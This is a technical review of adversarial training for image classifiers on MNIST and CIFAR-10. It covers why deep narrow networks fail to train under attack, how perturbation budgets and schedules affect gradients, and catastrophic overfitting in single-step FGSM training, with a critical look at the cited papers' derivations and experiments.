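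One step in the proof is loose because the bound should cover the most sensitive input anywhere, but the Jacobian's distribution describes an input chosen independently of the weights. This problem disappears, and the bound becomes an equality, when perturbations are small enough to stay within one linear region. In random networks with three layers of 40,000 neurons, the measured losses were close to the bound. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the losses fell below the bound as depth increased, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to PGD failing to find the worst perturbations.

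Separate work supports the link between adversarial training and the Jacobian. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proved that PGD training on differences between clean and perturbed logits is equivalent to penalising the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced the Jacobian's singular values, and the perturbations lined up with the directions that the network stretched most.

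### How the bound shrinks the weights

To follow the weights during training, Kumano and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with its bound. In a plain ReLU network, $\chi$ depends only on the sum of the squared weights, $\chi = \frac{1}{2dN}\sum W^2$. Differentiating the bound with respect to a single weight gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\big(\varepsilon\kappa\chi^{d/2}\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\kappa}{2N}\,\chi^{d/2-1}\, W.$$

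Gradient descent therefore pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. This is the same effect as weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each update. If $\chi$ starts at 1 and the ordinary loss leaves the weight variance unchanged, the variance falls linearly at first:

$$\sigma_w^2(t) = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon\kappa}{2N}\,t\right)\sigma_w^2(0).$$

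Time $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. A larger budget or a larger image speeds up the shrinkage, and a wider network slows it down. The formula assumes that training has changed the weights so little that they still behave like independent random numbers. Kumano and colleagues express this condition as $t \ll N$.

For an MNIST network with 1,000 neurons per layer and a budget of 0.1, the pull is equivalent to weight decay with a coefficient of about 0.0011. This value is not extreme, since *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that 0.0005 worked best for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and that removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy by about five percentage points. However, those results came from residual networks, where Kumano and colleagues' theory predicts that shrinking the weights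 is harmless.

### When a plain network stops being trainable

The ratio between the mean squared gradient at the first layer and at the last is $\chi^d$. Kumano and colleagues call a network trainable if this ratio stays between a lower limit $m$ and an upper limit $M$. For a plain network the lower limit means

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2} \ge m^{1/d}.$$

The more layers there are, the closer $\chi$ has to stay to 1. Suppose the squared gradient may fall to one ten-thousandth of its size, $m = 10^{-4}$, which means that its length may fall to one hundredth. Weight variance may then fall by 60% in a network with 10 layers, by 37% with 20 layers and by 21% with 40. Combining this limit with the linear formula gives the time at which the network stops being trainable,

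$$t = \frac{2N\,(1 - m^{1/d})}{\varepsilon\kappa}.$$

For MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the results are:

| Depth | Allowed fall in weight variance | Time limit at width 256 | Time limit at width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 138 | 276 |
| 20 | 37% | 85 | 169 |
| 40 | 21% | 47 | 94 |

Even if $\chi$ starts at 1, the adversarial loss keeps reducing it. Doubling the width doubles the time this takes, and tripling the perturbation budget cuts it to a third. The theorem that deep plain networks are not adversarially trainable rests on this decline.

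Schoenholz and colleagues' depth limit of $6\xi$ gives some support for the choice of $m$. It corresponds to a squared-gradient ratio of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, so a limit of $10^{-4}$ is, if anything, loose.

In a residual network, each block multiplies the mean squared gradient by $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$ in Kumano and colleagues' setup. This factor cannot fall below 1, so small weights cannot make the gradient vanish. With a starting variance of 0.01, twenty blocks increase the squared gradient by about 10%, and shrinking the weights brings the factor even closer to 1. A residual network can also recover from a bad start. At a starting variance of 2, twenty blocks would multiply the squared gradient by about a million, but the bound on the adversarial loss would also be enormous, so minimizing it would quickly shrink the weights until the gradients reached a manageable size.

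### Depth, width and capacity

Kumano and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. They measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the size of the weights with the sensitivity of the outputs to them. For a plain network with $K$ outputs that starts at $\chi = 1$, they derive an expected norm of

$$dK\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon\kappa\, d}{2N}\,t\right).$$

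Depth raises the initial capacity in proportion to $d$, but the rate of loss grows with $d^2/N$. They therefore recommend keeping $d^2/N$ constant, so that a network with twice the depth has four times the width. Such a network has 32 times as many weights, since the number of weights is $dN^2$. The share of the initial capacity that is lost depends on $d/N$, so a less demanding rule is to double the width along with the depth, which keeps that share constant.

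The experiments agree with the general pattern. During 500 steps of adversarial training on MNIST, networks with 20 layers started with a higher norm than networks with 10, but their norm fell much faster, while widths of up to 10,000 neurons preserved it. The measured values differed from the predicted ones, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to an independence assumption that does not hold exactly.

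But the Fisher–Rao norm is a questionable measure of capacity here. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^d$, so the exact norm is $d^2$ times the sum of the squared logits. A falling norm may then mean only that the logits are shrinking, which does not change the predicted labels. The result is also not independent evidence of damage, because the norm falls in proportion to $\chi^d$, the same quantity as the gradient ratio.

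### Training plain networks on MNIST

To test the trainability theorem, Kumano and colleagues trained plain networks with up to about 40 layers and 800 neurons per layer, all starting at $\chi = 1$. Ordinary training reached high accuracy on the training images at every depth and width, but adversarial training failed when the network was deep and narrow. With 20 layers and a stated budget of 0.3, a network of width 256 could not fit the training images, but one of width 512 could. Residual networks did not have this problem.

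The failing networks could learn the same images without an attack, so poor initial gradients did not cause the failure. The random fluctuations that Hanin described did not cause it either, because they are small in networks of this size. Twenty layers of 256 neurons give a sum of reciprocal widths of only about 0.08.

The theory predicts the boundary between success and failure only after one constant, the time, is fitted. Kumano and colleagues drew the predicted boundary for times of 100, 160 and 250 and found that 160 matched the results. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical prediction for this value, so the experiment tests the shape of the boundary but not its position. With a time of 160 and a budget of 0.1, the predicted critical width is about 300 for 10 layers, 480 for 20 and 870 for 40.

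The budget is uncertain, because the main text gives it as 0.3 and the appendix as 0.1. At 0.3, the boundary for a time of 160 would cross depth 20 at a width of about 1,450, well outside the tested range. At 0.1, it crosses at about 480, between the width that failed and the one that succeeded. The plotted boundary therefore used 0.1, and the experiment probably did too.

### Whether the weights shrink enough

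Kumano and colleagues measured the shrinkage in a separate experiment, using ten-layer networks and a budget of 0.3. At a width of 1,000, weight variance fell from 2.0000 to about 1.9985 in 2,000 steps. It fell more than under ordinary training or their version of weight decay, and the drop matched the linear formula. The appendix gives the learning rate as both 0.001 and 0.0001, but only 0.0001 fits the plotted prediction, so the 2,000 steps cover a time of just 0.2.

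A fall from 2.0000 to 1.9985 is less than 0.1%. Over ten layers, it reduces the squared gradient by less than 1%, whereas the trainability limit allows a ten-thousandfold reduction. At the predicted rate, this network would need about 1.8 million steps to lose 60% of its variance. The experiment shows that the shrinkage exists and that its initial rate is close to the predicted one, but it doesn't show whether the shrinkage ever becomes large enough to stop training.

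The networks that failed had even less time. Kumano and colleagues stopped a run if training accuracy had not improved for 200 steps, so a network that never started learning would have trained for only a few hundred. At the higher of their two learning rates, 0.001, 200 steps amount to a time of 0.2. By the linear formula, a network of width 256 with a budget of 0.1 would lose about 0.09% of its weight variance in that time. With 20 layers, it would need 85,000 steps to lose the required 37%.

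That comparison assumes plain gradient descent, but the networks that failed were trained with Adam, which enlarges small gradients, so a weight can move by roughly the learning rate at every step even if its gradient is tiny. In a layer of 256 neurons, a typical weight starts with a magnitude of about 0.09. If every step moved such weights 0.001 closer to zero, the network would leave the trainable range in about 18 steps. Real gradients also depend on the ordinary loss and vary between mini-batches, so the weights would not all move steadily towards zero. Shrinkage under Adam could still be fast enough to explain the failures, but Kumano and colleagues' formula does not cover it, and they do not report the weight variance of the networks that failed.

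The linear formula also breaks down well before the point where the theorem needs it. The pull on the weights contains the factor $\chi^{d/2-1}$, which fades as the weights shrink. Kumano and colleagues' own differential equation has the exact solution

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2(t)}{\sigma_w^2(0)} = \left[1 + \Big(\frac{d}{2}-1\Big)\frac{\varepsilon\kappa}{2N}\,t\right]^{-1/(d/2-1)}.$$

With 20 layers, the pull has dropped to under 2% of its initial strength by the time the variance has fallen by 37%, so the network takes about 19 times as long to reach the limit as the linear formula predicts. The derivation also drops a factor of 2 when it squares the updated weight. The predicted pull should therefore be twice as strong, which partly offsets the slowdown. With both corrections, the times in the table become eight to ten times longer. For 20 layers and a budget of 0.1, the corrected time is about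 three times the width, although the theory assumes it is much smaller than the width.

Kumano and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the approximation fails early. In ordinary training of a three-layer network with 10,000 neurons per layer, the gap between the measured adversarial loss and its bound widened within 1,000 steps for three of the four norm combinations they discuss. At a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 steps amount to a time of 1, far short of 160.

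### The ordinary loss and other ways to fail

The linear formula also assumes that the ordinary loss does not change the weight variance. This is reasonable on average for a random network, but not once the network starts to learn. If the logits already favour the correct labels, larger weights make the network more confident and lower the cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training makes the weights larger. *Optimal Condition for Initialization Variance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the weight variance of a three-layer network changed during training with stochastic gradient descent, apparently towards a locally optimal value.

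Over a full training run, the upward push on weight norms can be stronger than the downward one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that adversarially trained networks have larger weight norms than ordinarily trained ones. They also found that larger norms accompanied a wider gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The larger norms are evidence against steady shrinkage throughout training, though the weights could still shrink briefly at the start.

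The pull towards small weights also depends on the form of the adversarial loss. Kumano and colleagues' loss penalises the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, which a network can always reduce by making all its outputs smaller. With Mądry and colleagues' loss, smaller logits reduce the loss only on images that the attack has fooled, and increase it on images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The pull may therefore be much weaker in standard PGD training. TRADES is closer to Kumano and colleagues' loss because it also penalises differences between clean and perturbed predictions.

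Even with their loss, a network does not have to shrink all its weights. The bound depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so it allows only uniform shrinkage, but the real loss depends on how the Jacobian acts near the training images. Roth and colleagues' results suggest that a network could shrink the Jacobian in the few directions that an attacker uses and leave it nearly unchanged in the others. Gradients could still reach the early layers along those directions that are nearly unchanged.

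The failing networks may instead have learned to give every image the same output. That brings the adversarial loss to zero and leaves a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes. At the start of training, the adversarial loss adds up to 2.2 at a budget of 0.1 and 6.7 at a budget of 0.3, so a constant output is a quick way to lower the total. Layers in which every ReLU has become inactive would produce the same result. Unlike the shrinkage theory, neither account explains by itself why extra width helps. Recording the weight variance in the failing runs, or repeating them with the variance held fixed, would show which explanation is right.

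### Evidence on width after full training

Kumano and colleagues also trained residual networks for 200 passes through the data and tested them with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.1, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Networks with the same number of weights differed greatly depending on their shape:

| Weights | Layers × width | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
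| 312,500 | 5 × 250 | 45.8% | 33.1% |
| 312,500 | 20 × 125 | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| 1.25 million | 5 × 500 | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| 1.25 million | 20 × 250 | 48.1% | 34.0% |
| 5 million | 5 × 1,000 | 89.8% | 67.9% |
| 5 million | 20 × 500 | 73.4% | 50.8% |

At a fixed width of 1,000, going from 5 to 20 layers lowered robust accuracy on MNIST only from 89.8% to 87.9%. Width mattered more than depth. But these were residual networks, whose gradients should neither vanish nor explode according to the theory, so the benefit of width probably has little to do with vanishing gradients.

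Kumano and colleagues cite an earlier study of residual networks on CIFAR-10 in which wider networks were not necessarily more robust, because width also made their outputs less stable under perturbation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, proved that width improves average robustness in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, and reduces it in smaller ones. They also found that, when training barely changes the weights, depth improves robustness with a starting variance of $1/N$ but reduces it with He initialisation. In a ReLU network, a variance of $1/N$ means $\chi = 1/2$, so gradients vanish in the same setting where depth improves robustness.

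*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found a similar role for width by counting a network's features, the distinct patterns in its internal signals. In single-layer networks on MNIST, stronger adversarial training reduced the number of features at widths of 8 to 32 neurons and increased it at widths of 128 to 512. The reduction fits the idea that narrow networks lose capacity under adversarial training, but the wide networks gained features, whereas Kumano and colleagues predict only a slower loss. These single-layer experiments do not test the effect of depth.

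The trainability theorem seems to have had no direct follow-up. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) still lists adversarial training of infinitely wide networks as future work and suggests that this could guide the choice of architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that very wide networks can achieve the best possible error rate under attack in regression problems if training stops early. Without early stopping, the adversarial error of a network that fits its training data exactly can grow without limit. These results hold for infinite width, and the paper leaves open the case of finite width, where Kumano and colleagues saw training fail.

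## Why large perturbations make training harder to start and to finish

Adversarial training can be difficult even in a network whose gradients neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers. The loss depends on the worst perturbation of each image, and that perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects the weight gradient throughout training in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. With a large perturbation budget, the gradient was unusually small at the start and stayed large at the end.

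### A model with one weight

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has a single weight $\theta$, a single training input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$. Without an attacker, training makes $\theta$ more and more negative, which brings the loss towards zero. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can replace the input with any number between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The input that maximizes the loss is $1+\varepsilon$ if $\theta$ is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ if it is negative, so it switches abruptly as $\theta$ passes through zero.

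At $\theta = 0$, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is half the input. The adversarial loss therefore has two different slopes there:

| Budget | Slope just below zero | Slope just above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The loss is continuous but has a kink at zero, where the slopes on either side differ by an amount equal to the perturbation budget. The kink therefore gets sharper as the budget grows.

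With a budget of 0.6, gradient descent still moves the weight in the right direction on both sides of the kink. Just below zero, the slope is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training, so progress there is slower. With any budget above 1, such as 1.2, an attacker can flip the sign of the input, so the worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the model gives every input a probability of 0.5. Training therefore produces a constant classifier even when the optimiser works correctly.

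Gradient descent also has trouble converging to such a minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight just above zero drops by about 0.11, then takes about ten steps of 0.01 to get back, and the next large step lowers it again. The gradient stays the same size at any distance from this minimum, whereas it would shrink as the weight approached a smooth one.

Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough budget also makes zero weights optimal for linear classifiers with several classes. The simplest case is an attacker that can turn an image into all zeros. Any linear classifier without biases then gives all $K$ classes the same logit, so its worst-case loss is at least $\log K$, and zero weights give a loss of exactly $\log K$. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, because their loss is not convex.

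### How far the gradient can jump

For a general network, Liu and colleagues assume that the weight gradient changes at a limited rate, $L_{\theta\theta}$, when the weights change and at a limited rate, $L_{\theta x}$, when the input changes. They then prove that the gradient of the adversarial loss satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

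The proof changes the weights and the image separately. Moving from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ with the perturbed image held fixed gives the first term. Replacing the worst image for $\theta_1$ with the worst image for $\theta_2$ gives the second term, $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$, because both images lie within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image and so are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Only the first term disappears as the two sets of weights get closer, so almost identical weights can have very different gradients, which Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering. In the one-weight model, $L_{\theta x}$ is 1/2 at $\theta = 0$, so the second term equals $\varepsilon$, the size of the jump in the table. ReLU networks also have their own kinks, which add two constants to the bound. Smooth activation functions remove those constants but not the second term.

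A second theorem concerns the end of training. With no attacker, stochastic gradient descent on a smooth loss eventually brings the gradient close to zero. For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues can only bound the probability that the gradient exceeds $\gamma\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. They give it as less than $4/(\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4)$, but the last step of their proof contains an algebra error. The corrected bound is $4/(\gamma-2)^2$, which is informative only when $\gamma$ is above 4. Because both are upper bounds, large gradients could persist, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

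### Why the choice of norm matters

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) object in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound does not prove that kinks exist. The bound allows for the worst image to jump across the whole perturbation budget, but if that image moves smoothly as the weights change, the gradient changes smoothly too.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves each input of a linear classifier by the full $\varepsilon$, in a direction set by the sign of that input's weight. If the weights change from $(2,\ 0.01)$ to $(2,\ -0.01)$, the perturbation of the second input jumps by $2\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ attacker perturbs each input in proportion to its weight, so the second input's perturbation changes by only about $0.01\varepsilon$. Kanai and colleagues proved that in binary linear classifiers, the adversarial loss under $\ell_2$ attacks can have a kink only where all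 the weights are zero, while under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it can have one wherever any weight crosses zero.

In deep networks, the loss is provably locally smooth when the worst image is a clear peak of the loss strictly inside the budget, and also when it lies at the edge of an $\ell_2$ budget. The proofs do not cover the edge of an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the most common setting in adversarial training. They also assume that the attack follows the same peak from one update to the next. If PGD switches between peaks, the gradient can jump under either norm.

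A flat peak in the loss moves further than a sharp one when the weights change. Robustness requires flattening the loss around each image, which can therefore make the weight gradient change faster during training.

Kanai and colleagues tested whether a smoother loss helps by using EntropySGD, an optimiser that in effect averages over nearby weights. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 49.2%. Training was faster, but robust accuracy on the training images ended lower than with the ordinary optimiser, so some of the gain probably came from less overfitting.

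### When the gradient points the wrong way

Several perturbations can be equally harmful to the same image. Mądry and colleagues argued from Danskin's theorem that the weight gradient at any worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the loss at any learning rate.

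Suppose two perturbations of an image cause the same worst-case loss and have weight gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A small step against the first gradient lowers the loss for the first perturbation but raises it for the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step in the direction $(0, -1)$ would lower both. The usual method needs a single worst input, which even a perfect inner search does not guarantee.

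Latorre and colleagues developed a method that looks for a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still gave better results in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain this. PGD training can follow wrong directions, but this doesn't seem to be what limits the networks people usually train.

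### Small gradients early, large ones late

Liu and colleagues measured the length of the weight gradient during the first and last 2,000 updates of ResNet-18 training on CIFAR-10. At the start, larger perturbation budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights moved less, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. At the end, the gradient was almost zero with ordinary training, but with adversarial training it grew with the budget. Networks trained on MNIST showed the same pattern.

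The paper calls the late gradients "non-vanishing", meaning that the length of the whole gradient does not approach zero as training finishes. This length combines all the layers into one number, so it does not show whether gradients vanish across layers, even early in training when it is small.

Gradients that stay large late in training may also have a simpler cause than kinks in the loss. Liu and colleagues measured gradients on mini-batches. An ordinarily trained network fits nearly all its training images, so each image contributes almost nothing to the gradient. An adversarially trained network still gets many attacked images wrong, and their gradients can cancel over the whole dataset without cancelling in every mini-batch. The mini-batch gradients would then stay large even at a smooth minimum.

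Two other measurements give more direct evidence that the loss changes shape. The first used the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues measure the curvature in the most sharply curved directions, and they rose with the perturbation budget, so training ended in sharper minima. For the second, Liu and colleagues moved a trained network's weights slightly in two opposite directions and compared the resulting adversarial perturbations. The perturbations stayed very similar along a random direction but differed much more along the most curved one. The adversarial perturbations therefore change quickly where the loss is sharpest, although this test cannot distinguish a sudden switch from a fast, smooth change.

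### Layers that stop responding

A ReLU network can resist every perturbation by giving the same output for every input. If every neuron in a layer is inactive for all the training images, the layer outputs zeros whatever the attacker does. In a plain network, the later layers then receive a constant input and produce a constant output. The gradient also vanishes entirely at the dead layer, rather than shrinking over many layers, so the layers before it stop learning.

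Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks trained with large budgets. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, their two narrowest networks, which had four or eight channels in the first layer, failed to train when the budget was held constant. A wide layer is less likely to die because more neurons have to become inactive at once. Dead layers could therefore explain why extra width helped in Kumano and colleagues' experiments.

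### Updates dominated by a few images

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, offer an explanation that does not need kinks. They assume that the attack does not switch any ReLU on or off, so the network is linear around each image, and they ignore the limit on the perturbation. An attack that follows the raw gradient then speeds itself up, because each step increases the gradient used for the next. For a network with two classes and a single logit $z$, the attack multiplies the input gradient by roughly

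$$e^{A}, \qquad A = \beta\, p(1-p)\, \|\nabla_x z\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the step size times the number of steps and $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p = 0.5$, where the network's prediction is least certain. An image with $A = 1$ has its gradient multiplied by 2.7, and one with $A = 5$ by 148. The effect on the weight gradient also grows exponentially with $A$, so a few images with uncertain predictions, to which the network is very sensitive, dominate the update. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the weights oscillate in the directions set by these images. In their tests on MNIST, the average change that the attack made to the weight gradient pointed in a similar direction to the change for the images with the highest $A$.

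The exponential growth does not carry over directly to PGD, which takes steps of fixed size and stays within a budget. Cheng and colleagues found that normalising the perturbation reduces the imbalance between images but does not remove it. Their analysis explains high curvature and noisy updates, but it cannot confirm Liu and colleagues' kinks because it leaves out the budget limit, which Kanai and colleagues identified as a cause of the kinks. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* supports the explanation of noisy updates, having measured larger and more variable gradients in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Its proposed optimiser regulates how much each image contributes to the update.

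### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets cause the slow start, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues started with a budget of zero and raised it along a straight line or a cosine curve until it reached the target. On CIFAR-10, this took half the training period. They also tried periodic adversarial scheduling, which resets the budget and the learning rate after 100 and 150 of the 200 passes through the data. It saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of all three. The error rates under PGD were:

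| Network and target budget | Constant | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, 0.4 | 8.58% | 6.64% | 6.69% |
| VGG (plain network), CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.22% | 56.06% | 56.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.00% | 53.95% | 53.46% |
| Three ResNet-18 networks combined, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.98% | 48.57% | 48.60% |

Gradually increasing the perturbation budget helped most on MNIST, where the budget was largest. It also made training work across a wider range of learning rates and for the two narrow networks that had failed without it. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have the same effect, and some of those runs failed to converge. On CIFAR-10, combining three networks reduced the error far more than the budget schedule did.

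Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found no benefit from raising the budget gradually to 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 passes and raised the budget over the first 10, 15 or 20. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.5% with a constant budget and between 48.2% and 48.5% with the gradual increase. They evaluated the version of each network that did best under PGD, whereas Liu and colleagues evaluated the final one. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls late in the run as the network overfits. Liu and colleagues' schedule spends fewer passes at the full budget, so its small gain on CIFAR-10 may come from less overfitting rather than an easier start.

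*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) found that starting with weaker attacks improved robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but that the gain shrank as the budget fell to 2/255, which fits the view that the difficulty grows with the budget. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), 70 passes of FGSM training at 4/255 followed by PGD training at 8/255 gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training alone, but that schedule changed the attack as well as the budget.

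Budget schedules are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains at half the budget first, citing the small early gradients, and *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) proposes raising the budget linearly to 8/255. Certified training also uses budget schedules for stability, as in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023).

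### Starting from a network trained on smaller perturbations

At still larger budgets, training may not start. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the training loss hardly fell with budgets above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, changing the optimiser, the batch size, the architecture or the random initialisation did not help.

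Their solution was to train at a smaller budget first and start from the resulting weights. A network trained on MNIST at 0.3 had 15% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, and 90% after five more training passes at 0.4. A CIFAR-10 network moved from 8/255 to 16/255 in the same way had 32% accuracy at the larger budget and 75% clean accuracy, compared with 18% and 87% for a network trained only at 8/255. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work.

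These results suggest that good weights exist at budgets where training from random weights fails to find them. In the one-weight model with a budget of 1.2, by contrast, no better weight exists. Shaeiri and colleagues also calculated the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the loss along this line was convex at small budgets but not at large ones. When it started from weights already trained at a budget of 0.3, the loss was close to convex even at larger budgets.

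However, these thresholds are not fixed limits. Liu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. Shaeiri and colleagues tried no rate below 0.001, which may be why their runs stalled. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues report 29.2% accuracy under 10-step PGD for a model trained with a single-step method at 16/255.

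Raising the budget by 0.01 per pass also worked on MNIST, reaching 91% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several gradual schedules, but the networks either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy. They did not explain why a single jump from 8/255 worked when gradual increases did not.

Accuracy at very large budgets also needs careful checking. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Shaeiri and colleagues' network trained at 0.5 appeared to have 80% robust accuracy, and it passed many standard checks for gradient masking. PGD with smaller steps reduced the measured accuracy to 30%, and an attack using the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to 14–20%.

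The same stronger attacks barely affected the network trained at 0.4, but its 90% accuracy may still be an overestimate. Liu and colleagues tested two networks at that budget with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The network trained with a constant budget had an error of 8.6% under PGD and 19.6% under Square Attack. The network trained with the cosine schedule did better under both attacks, with errors of 6.6% and 16.8%, but PGD had missed more than half of the errors for both networks.

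## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training

Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it works only while the input gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. Partway through training, that condition can fail within about a hundred batches, and the network then loses most of its robustness to PGD while remaining robust to FGSM.

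### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated that an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ raises a nearly linear loss by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus this penalty on the input gradient. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, use this approximation to explain when single-step training fails.

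For the single neuron from the first section, the input gradient is $(-0.62, 0.31)$, with an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.93. With a budget of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.093, and it actually rises by 0.103. The gradient gets slightly larger as the input moves but keeps its direction, so FGSM still finds the worst input.

FGSM fails when the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget. Suppose that along the attack direction the loss climbs from 0.5 to 3 at a distance of 4/255, then falls to 0.2 at 8/255. FGSM takes the full 8/255 step and returns an image that is easier to classify than the original, so training on that image gives the network no signal to lower the peak at 4/255. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak.

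Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a network that had lost its robustness during FGSM training at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM with a budget of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network is robust only to certain perturbation sizes.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) use gradient alignment to measure how much the input gradient changes direction near an image. Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at the image and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region.

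### How the collapse unfolds

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy under PGD attack falls to 0% even on the training images, where an ordinarily overfitted network still does well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 23 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

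Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the network with those weights had a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

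Measurements taken once per pass gave no reliable warning of the fall in PGD accuracy. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches beforehand. The images that the network had classified by the smallest margin tended to fail first, and a second, independently trained network failed on images in a similar order.

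A short PGD attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD broke the network, which is a clear case of gradient masking.

### Random starts and larger noise

Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point inside the perturbation budget, took one step and clipped the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0% to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. Training took 12 minutes. Training with 7-step PGD and the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell back to 0%.

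Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion that random starts work by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes almost every value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so they forced PGD perturbations to the same extreme values. Training still worked, with 50.6% accuracy compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential.

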